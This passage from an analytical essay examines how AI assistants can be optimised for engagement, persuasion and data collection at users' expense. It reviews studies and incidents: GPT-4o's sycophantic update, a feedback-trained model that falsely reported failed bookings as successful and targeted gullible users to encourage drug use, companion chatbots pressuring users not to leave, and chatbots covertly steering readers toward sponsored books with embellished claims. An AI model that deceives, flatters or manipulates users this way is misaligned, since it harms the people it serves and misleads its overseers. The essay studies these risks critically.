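A company that saw only the middle column would think it was improving its product until its users left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the most use leaves the user with no net benefit.

Now suppose the company removes all moreishness and instead makes content that interests system 2 for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.8. Visits average five items, as they did when *p* was 0.75, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 1. The company cannot tell from session length alone which of the two products it has built.

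The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. Giving up advertising would therefore remove a conflict of interest from an assistant but would not correct this mistake.

Use and benefit can also diverge without any impulse to continue, when content gives system 2 (the user's deliberate side) less per item and takes longer to satisfy it. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that gives a recipe one step per message does much the same. Moreishness, the pull to keep going, can sometimes help the user. A joke may make a grammar lesson both harder to stop and more valuable, and some moreishness can then leave the learner better off, but the amount that maximises use is still too much.

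The model fits an assistant only loosely, because it treats items as independent, while each turn in a conversation builds on earlier ones. It also treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgement, since someone who regrets an evening of gossip may have needed it. Finally, it assumes that system 2 decides whether to visit. A notification that prompts an impulsive visit weakens that safeguard, so use could continue past the point at which the user in the table quits.

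### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, it was clear that the updated model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

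According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals used in training. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

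OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who received the new version in a live experiment seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when live experiments look good.

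In Lange's terms, this looks like a failure of care involving a satisfaction metric. OpenAI's live experiments also record usage patterns, but nothing in its account suggests that it chose the update to increase use, and it reversed the change within days. The account is the company's own and does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Still, the episode shows how easily a company can mistake users' approval for benefit to them, even when it is well placed to check. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

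User feedback may explain less about sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish their training data and a copy of the model after each stage. It appeared to arise mainly in the initial training on text and in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. This finding counts against Lange's view that sycophancy is a systematic product of human feedback. It does not rule out feedback as a cause of the sycophancy in the April update, since feedback can amplify a tendency that earlier stages created. But the finding makes it harder for a developer to say that flattery is simply what users asked for.

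Flattery can also be good for business. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic answers led people to trust the models more, so a developer that curbs sycophancy may lose engagement.

### Training on users' reactions

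Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, optimized much further for the same kind of signal. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model towards the highly rated answers and away from the poorly rated ones, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

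Within a few rounds, the model had learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they could not see the error and tended to rate it lower for mentioning one. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged drug use in people who wanted encouragement. The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and left a small minority gullible, with hints about each user's character in the background information. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their drug use while treating everyone else properly.

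A company that monitored average satisfaction would notice nothing wrong, since the gullible users were pleased too. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

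The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training can lead a system to find vulnerable people, but not how often commercial training does this. Lange cites a related 2024 argument by Carroll and colleagues that maximising engagement rewards a system for shifting people's preferences towards whatever it can satisfy more easily.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn "love" reactions from users. People tend to leave these as they finish a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which would answer "ok" with a farewell. This presumably didn't increase engagement. Training on a reaction encourages whatever behavior accompanies it, and the developer may not know what that is until users complain.

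### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular ones respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then announced that it was leaving. Five of the apps used emotional pressure to keep the user there in an average of 37.4% of their replies to the goodbye, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Their chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded loneliness or role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used no emotional pressure.

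In a later experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them "one more thing" before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also increased use, but by less. Enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", while anger led people to write more after all five manipulative replies. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

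This experiment shows engagement without benefit about as clearly as an experiment could, but it has limits. People stayed less than a minute and a half longer, at the end of a paid study, and nobody measured whether this left them worse off. The audit also doesn't prove that any company made delaying users' departure an objective. A model might plead with users to stay because its training data included many love stories, even if the company never encouraged it. However, a company that selects versions by time spent has little reason to remove the pleading, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without it.

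Another experiment tested whether such replies would drive customers away. Each of the 1,137 participants read one reply and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to quit the app. Arm-grabbing scored 74, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. "One more thing", the tactic that had worked best, scored 43, so it made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did.

### Weeks and months of use

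In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had their own experiences. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

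In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap shrank to 4 points. People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful overall, and warmth made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health. But people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues classify 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person falls into this group.

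The largest group, 45.2%, came to like the AI more as they grew attached to it. The trial measured "wanting" as sadness at parting, which rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. So the trial is not evidence of widespread addiction. However, it shows that ratings from a first conversation, which developers typically train on, overstate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant a month later.

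Studies of chatbot use heavier than ten minutes a day mostly rely on people who chose to use it that much. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person, but the effects were small and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The researchers also measured later use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so isolation may have led people to the chatbot. In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, which *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises, heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, but it is similarly unclear which caused which.

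*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The results are somewhat reassuring, as chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later.

Harm may be concentrated in a small share of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on mental health limited, but cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people. A trial with a few thousand participants could easily miss an effect on such a small share of users.

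Developers could detect gradual changes more easily than anyone else. Lange points out that a user who reads one exchange at a time cannot see a change that takes months, while the developer can see it across many users' records. He argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern and does not look for it has already breached the duty of care. He also acknowledges that looking for it requires the company to watch its users more closely.

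### When retention is evidence of value

Most businesses treat returning customers as a sign of quality, and they are usually right. People go back to a good dentist, for example. An assistant's maker could say the same of its returning users, and add that outsiders have no right to decide how adults spend their evenings.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. Its users predict their own behaviour well, so they return only if the visit is worth at least as much to them as the alternative. But when *p* is 0.8 in the table, they keep returning for a net benefit of zero. Return visits can therefore show that a product is not making its users worse off, but not that a change which increased those visits was an improvement.

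Even that reassurance depends on the alternative staying the same. If someone spends so many evenings with an assistant that they lose touch with their friends, *W* falls. The assistant then looks better by comparison, so the person uses it more even though their life has got worse. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

Retention is better evidence that users benefit when nothing on offer strongly tempts them to keep going and everything has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit under those conditions. An assistant that files tax returns probably meets the first condition, since people rarely file returns on impulse. Retention is also better evidence when users start their visits themselves and could move their history to a competitor.

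A company that isn't sure can ask its users how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the average difference is exactly the *p*/(1 − *p*) items due to system 1. The company can also check whether people who stay longer report more benefit. If reported benefit rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. Given what Kirk and colleagues found about first impressions, the company should ask again some weeks later. It can keep counting return visits, but it has to stop treating them as the goal.

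### Streaks and requested nagging

Suppose a language tutor displays a streak, the number of consecutive days the learner has practised, and resets it to zero after a missed day. Regular practice is a sensible way to learn, and some people want a streak because they know they would otherwise skip days. But a learner with a 200-day streak may open the app at ten to midnight and rush through the easiest lesson to protect it, which gives the company another day of engagement but teaches the learner almost nothing.

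Whether the streak is a retention device depends on how the company chooses its rules. If the company tries allowing one rest day a week, finds that daily visits fall while test scores hold steady, and withdraws the rest day, it is pursuing retention and needs the learner's permission. If it keeps whichever version leaves people speaking better after three months, any extra visits are a by-product of teaching. Learners cannot see how the company makes this choice, so the tutor should leave streaks off until a learner chooses them, and should let the learner set rest days and switch the streak off without losing anything else.

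The case is harder when the user asks for persistence. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get them out for a half-hour walk every morning and not to accept excuses. The assistant now has permission to interrupt and to persist after a first refusal, which is uncomfortably close to what the companion apps did. But its persistence gets the user out of the door, whereas theirs kept people in the chat. If it works, the user may walk every day after two months and stop needing reminders, which would look like a lost customer on a retention chart.

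The permission covers only the walk. An assistant that followed the reminder with a teaser about the day's news would be using an interruption the user had allowed to gain one they had not. It should also relent when the user is ill. If the user says one morning that they have changed their mind, the assistant has to choose between yesterday's instruction and today's, which is a general problem with permission given on behalf of one's later self.

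### Legal limits on engagement techniques

The survey, lawsuits and bill described here do not settle whether existing law restricts what a companion app may say to a departing user. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how liable an app's maker should be for the app's reply to a goodbye. A reply that described grabbing the user's arm scored 76 out of 100, but even a neutral goodbye scored 58, so the answers seem to reflect general suspicion as much as anything, and they do not show what the law forbids. De Freitas and colleagues also mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai, and Kirk and colleagues refer to lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. A lawsuit is an allegation and does not by itself establish a legal limit on engagement techniques. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is still only a bill.

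A rule against delaying goodbyes would be fairly easy to write, because the user has plainly said that they are leaving. Enforcing it through complaints would be harder, because a regulator would hear mostly about the less effective tactics. Replies that pleaded with users or described grabbing them by the arm made people more willing to quit and to warn others. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest but had neither effect.

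## Persuasion as an objective

An assistant can also serve a company by changing what its user decides. Suppose a user writes that their eight-year-old washing machine has started to leak and asks what to do. An assistant that informs them might reply that such leaks often come from a worn door seal, that replacing the seal costs about $90 while a similar new machine costs about $500, and that other parts of a machine that old may fail soon. The user can weigh these facts and choose whether to repair or replace the machine.

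An assistant that persuades aims for a particular outcome, such as the sale of a new washing machine. Without lying, it might open with the age of the user's current machine, spend a paragraph on how quietly new models spin, and mention the $90 repair last, with a remark that repairs add up. If the user hesitates, it offers another argument.

A manipulative assistant gets the sale by deceiving the user or bypassing their judgement. It might falsely claim that nobody makes the seal any more. Or it might find an old email in which the downstairs neighbour complained about water, and keep mentioning it until the user buys a machine to stop worrying.

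Whether the assistant needs permission depends on whose goal the influence serves and whether the user asked for it. When a user asks about a leak, plain information serves the user, who requested it. A sales pitch serves the seller, and the user didn't ask for one. Manipulation also serves the seller without a request, and it damages the judgement the user would need to resist it. A user who says "make the case for a new one" has asked for the same pitch. An assistant that notices the user's overdrawn bank account and argues hard for the repair is trying to serve the user, but the user didn't ask it to argue.

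The boundary between persuasion and manipulation depends partly on what the user believes about the speaker. Customers know that a salesman wants a sale, so they discount what he tells them. Users who think their assistant is impartial don't do this. Hidden persuasion by the assistant is close to deception even when everything it says is true, because users can be left with a false belief about why it is saying it.

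### Steering readers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much an assistant's pitch can influence people's choices. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles costing up to $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

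Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A labelled version had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. A concealed version was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

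| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
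| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not clearly change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share from 26.8% to 61.2%, so roughly one participant in three chose a sponsored book because the chatbot argued for it. The five models did not differ significantly. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

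Labels and a warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The data are consistent with a reduction of as much as 15 points, but even then nearly half would have chosen a sponsored book. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence more than the labels and warning did, but participants noticed bias hardly more often than with the neutral chatbot. A platform worried about complaints might accept the lost influence to keep the bias hidden.

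Satisfaction scores would not have revealed the persuasion. Participants rated their experience with the openly persuasive chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral chatbot and higher than with the search page (3.85).

Salvi and colleagues also compared how the chatbots described sponsored and other books in the same conversation. When the chatbots were told to persuade but not told to hide it, and sponsored books weren't labelled, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book. They praised the sponsored book, tied it to the reader's tastes and added caveats about the other books. They rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted, but they often embellished, for example with plausible statements about a book's critical reception that nothing in the catalogue supported.

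People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or barely described them. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so they cannot say that the hedging caused the choices. But comparing how such an assistant describes paid and unpaid options would reveal much more than checking only for false statements.

### What the steered readers lost

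After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else and were about as confident that the books suited them. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had convinced people rather than made them comply grudgingly. This is evidence against assuming that every steered choice is bad.

However, the experiment gave harm little chance to appear. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, the search component had already picked titles to fit the request, and sponsorship was random. A sponsored book was therefore, on average, about as good as the one next to it. In a real shop, the seller of a poor or overpriced product may have the most to gain from paying for promotion. Nor did participants spend their own money. About two-thirds of them preferred $1 to a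 book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most people cared little about their choice whether or not a chatbot had influenced it. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid out their price instead. They discovered this only after collecting the data, so it cannot have affected anyone's choice.)

Choices among cheap e-books are also weak evidence about costly purchases. People choosing a car loan may compare offers and ask a friend, which would make them harder to steer, but they are also less able to judge what they have bought. On a five-year loan of $20,000, paying 9% interest instead of 8% adds almost $580, and a borrower who never saw the cheaper offer might be as content as the e-book readers were. Asking people whether they stand by a choice cannot reveal a loss they don't know about. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results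 extend to electronics or financial products, and to assistants that people have used for months.

The debriefing came closer to measuring whether people felt wronged. The researchers explained the promotion, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice between book and cash again. In the version with unlabelled, unconcealed persuasion, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. The books were the same as before, so the people who gave them up presumably disliked how they had come to choose them, much as the heir could object to a profitable investment in the trustee's own venture. Most people who had chosen a book kept it. The drop in people choosing books was just as large where they had seen labels, which suggests that the labels had not told them everything they wanted to know.

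### Training a model to win

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade. A company could instead reward a model for text that sells, without mentioning persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the procedure with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

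The trained models usually won more customers, votes and attention than the originals. They also made more misleading claims in most cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

El and Zou emphasise percentages that make the rise in deception look larger than it was. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Three runs of the same check on the untrained model gave results between 1.76% and 2.54%, so the increase could easily be noise. The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% and repeated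 checks agreed closely. But in Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training.

El and Zou tried a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose again on average. Disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In the one test on real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So training on simulated customers made the pitches more appealing to humans, but nobody tested whether humans would also have rewarded the false claims.

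These results suggest that rewarding a model for winning sometimes makes it less honest, and that the developer cannot tell in advance when. This happens because the reward depends on what the customer chooses, so a made-up claim that the customer cannot check is rewarded as much as a true one. Under similar conditions, Williams and colleagues' model learned to report failed bookings as successful. Real customers may be stricter than simulated ones, because they can look things up and may find when the case arrives that it isn't silicone. El and Zou suggest that this might reduce the problem.

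OpenAI lets outside developers train some of its models further. Its service rejected El and Zou's attempt to do so with election material, but they found no comparable barrier to training for sales or for attention.

### AI against expert persuaders

Few people think a salesman should need written permission to make his case. One reason to treat an assistant differently is that its users take it for an adviser. Another is that it may be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

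Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying how the AI had argued and tried again, but they fell 4.1 points short of the AI.

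The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. How much they suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

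The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. This is reassuring about politics if the conversations are rare, but less so about shopping, because someone persuaded to buy a sofa still owns it after the persuasion wears off.

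The experiments do not show that AI is more persuasive than people in every setting. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and participants had agreed to take part. Experienced salespeople might have done better than debaters, and canvassers can do things in person that they cannot do in writing. Unlike the models in these experiments, a personal assistant knows its user and may already have their trust. That could make it more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

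### Whether every recommendation persuades

If giving people many facts is what persuades them, informing them may look like persuasion. When a user asks which washing machine to buy, any answer will change what they believe, and the assistant has to put one machine first. A restriction on persuasion might then seem to forbid all recommendations.

An assistant can persuade people without having persuasion as its objective. Suppose it recommends a machine, but the user sees that the machine is too wide for the kitchen and buys another. A company that judges the assistant by whether people end up with a suitable machine has no reason to count this as a failure. If the company instead judges it by sales of the recommended machine, it has made persuasion an objective and will prefer a version of the assistant that argues harder.

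In the book experiment, the neutral chatbot also recommended books, but it described sponsored and other books at almost the same length and in almost the same tone. Models can evidently recommend products without pitching them, and an outsider with access to the conversations can measure the difference. The experiment does not show what models do when their instructions let them choose between the user's interests and the company's.

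No description is perfectly neutral. Somebody has to decide whether to mention a product's price or its noise first, and the order may influence the user. The platform can order the details by the user's criteria, so that someone who lives above a light sleeper reads about noise first. It can also shuffle options that fit equally well. Some influence will remain, but it will not consistently favour whoever pays.

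Persuasion for a good cause is harder to judge. Salvi and colleagues mention that a shopping assistant could nudge people towards more sustainable products. If the company earns nothing from this, the rule against conflicts of interest does not apply, but Lange's duty of good faith still does, because a person who signs up for an assistant has not accepted the company's views on how to live. The assistant can list each product's energy use next to its price without urging the user to buy the greener one.

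An unrequested warning is different. If the user is about to reach into a leaking machine that is still plugged in, the assistant should tell them to unplug it, and insist if necessary. The user plainly does not want an electric shock, so the warning serves an end they already have. A default restriction can and should allow this without letting the assistant insist on a new machine.

### Talking someone out of smoking

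Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she wants to quit smoking, and that whenever she says she is going out for a cigarette, it should talk her out of going. She chose the goal and asked to be persuaded, so the assistant may argue in ways that would otherwise be inappropriate. It can leave out the pleasures of smoking, remind her what she said last week about running with her daughter, and answer her excuses with more arguments. The one-sidedness does not deceive her, because she asked for it and knows why.

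Her permission to argue against cigarettes does not extend to arguing for a particular brand of nicotine gum whose maker pays the platform, even though she never ruled that out. The gum might well help her, but she invited the assistant to press her when she feels weakest, and the maker would be using that invitation to sell gum. If she asks about gum, the assistant should go back to informing her and compare the products as it would for anyone else.

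Her permission also doesn't cover telling her that she will relapse if she cancels her subscription. That would use her fear of failure to keep her as a customer. The assistant would also exceed her permission if it tried to change her drinking or her weight, even if the company gained nothing, because she hasn't asked for help with those.

Lies are the most tempting way to exceed it, since they might work. The assistant could tell her that one cigarette tonight will undo a month of recovery. If she found out, she would have reason to doubt its true warnings too. If she is like the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, she probably wouldn't find out, and she might then make other health decisions based on the falsehood.

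An assistant should treat a user's request for persuasion as a request for honest argument unless she clearly says otherwise, and even then a platform would have good reason not to allow lies. If she let the assistant lie to her about smoking, she couldn't tell which of its statements about her lungs, her medicines or her test results to trust. People who set a clock ten minutes fast also arrange to be fooled, but only about the time, and they know it is wrong.

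### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law already forbids some manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains a list of banned practices, and the bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the German regulator's guidance (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*). The ban on manipulation covers companies that put a system on the market as well as those that use it. It has four conditions:

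- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

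The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all four conditions must hold for the ban to apply. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

The first draft of the ban mentioned only subliminal techniques. Some critics considered that term too narrow to capture manipulation by AI, as Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues (2023) report in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*. The European Parliament had the other techniques added. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final text also covers unintended distortion of people's judgement, which is relevant to models like El and Zou's that nobody told to deceive. A company that rewarded its model for sales could not escape the ban merely by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's judgement.

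The harm threshold excludes much more. The Act's preamble refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, but the Act does not define significant harm any further. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop paper on voice assistants, identifies this as a source of legal uncertainty, and Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, also calls the notion ambiguous. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend reading the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

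Ordinary commercial steering will therefore usually fall outside Article 5. The preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The concealed chatbot in the book experiment might meet the first three conditions, because it was instructed to hide its purpose and it changed what many people chose. But buying the wrong $7 novel is hardly a significant harm. There would be a much stronger case for applying Article 5 to an assistant that used the same methods to sell a ruinous loan to someone in debt.

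Most of what an assistant might recommend falls between the novel and the loan. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money, but this is true only where the other conditions are also met. A regulator could argue that an assistant that overcharges a million people by $20 each significantly harms them as a group, because the text mentions groups. The Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly makes that argument harder to win.

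Article 5 and a default restriction on persuasion cover different conduct. If an AI argued honestly but relentlessly for a sponsor's product, Article 5 would probably allow it, even if the buyer later regretted the purchase, because the AI would have used no manipulative or deceptive technique. A default restriction would forbid it unless the user had agreed, whether or not anyone could show a loss.

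The European Commission points out that EU consumer protection law, including the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, still applies in full to AI systems. The directive does not require significant harm, so if an assistant falsely told someone that the seal for their washing machine was no longer made, a regulator would probably find it easier to act under the directive than under Article 5.

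## Collecting personal data beyond the task

The assistant that used a neighbour's complaint to sell a washing machine could do so only because it had access to its user's old emails. Such access helps an assistant do its job, but it also gives the assistant's company information that the company can use for itself. Data extraction happens when the assistant or the company asks for, infers or keeps personal information that the user's task doesn't call for, or reuses personal information for something else. Asking, inferring and keeping aren't problems in themselves, because helpful assistants routinely do all three for the user's task.

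### Moving a cardiology appointment

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to move Thursday's cardiology appointment to the following week. The assistant can read her email and calendar and can contact the clinic.

| Act | What the task needs | What goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Which days and times suit her | Her income, or whether she lives alone |
| Inferring | From her calendar, that she needs an hour to reach the clinic | From several months of appointments, that her heart is getting worse |
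| Keeping | The new date, until the appointment is over | A permanent record of her visits to the clinic |
| Reusing | Nothing | Choosing advertisements, training a model, selling her details |

A question belongs to the task if a different answer would change what the assistant does for the user. If she asks it to book a clinic appointment, whether she prefers mornings affects which slot it requests, but her income doesn't affect the booking. A question about income might be reasonable if she asked for a cheaper clinic.

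Inference is harder to limit, because the user cannot see it happen and the assistant can hardly read a cardiologist's letter without learning that the user may have a heart problem. In practice, a restriction has to cover what the assistant does with the conclusion, such as adding it to a profile or mentioning it to someone else. The risk grows as the assistant gains access to more accounts. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent could infer cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. One missed appointment or unpaid bill means little, but a pattern of both might suggest that someone's memory is failing.

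Users often want an assistant to keep their data so that they don't have to repeat themselves. But data can be harder to withdraw once it has been reused. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days unless it needs the data for longer, for example for security or legal reasons. It also exempts content that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, if the user had allowed it to use their content to improve its models. Someone who deletes a conversation may therefore be too late to withdraw it from training.

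Genasci Smith and colleagues report that agents routinely get far broader access to accounts, files and passwords than any single task requires. They want Congress to limit agents to the data needed to carry out the user's instruction, which here might be the clinic's messages and two weeks of the calendar. The technical standards that connect agents to other services, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, do not impose this limit.

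### Purpose limitation and contextual integrity

Purpose limitation is the rule that a company may use a person's data only for the purpose they shared it for. The version in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to specify their purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it, an account of privacy she calls contextual integrity. Whether a flow fits depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and what terms it is shared on. A patient expects her cardiologist to send her test results to her family doctor, but not to her landlord.

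The two standards usually agree. If a platform used the woman's request to pick a life insurance advertisement, it would breach both, because she gave the information to change an appointment and people don't expect a booking to inform insurers' advertising. But suppose the new appointment clashes with a work meeting, and she has told the assistant to rearrange her week around it. The assistant writes to her manager that she has to see a cardiologist on Tuesday, when it could have said only that she has an appointment. This arguably respects purpose limitation, because the assistant used the information for the purpose she gave it for. But it violates contextual integrity, because patients don't normally expect their employers to learn which specialists they see.

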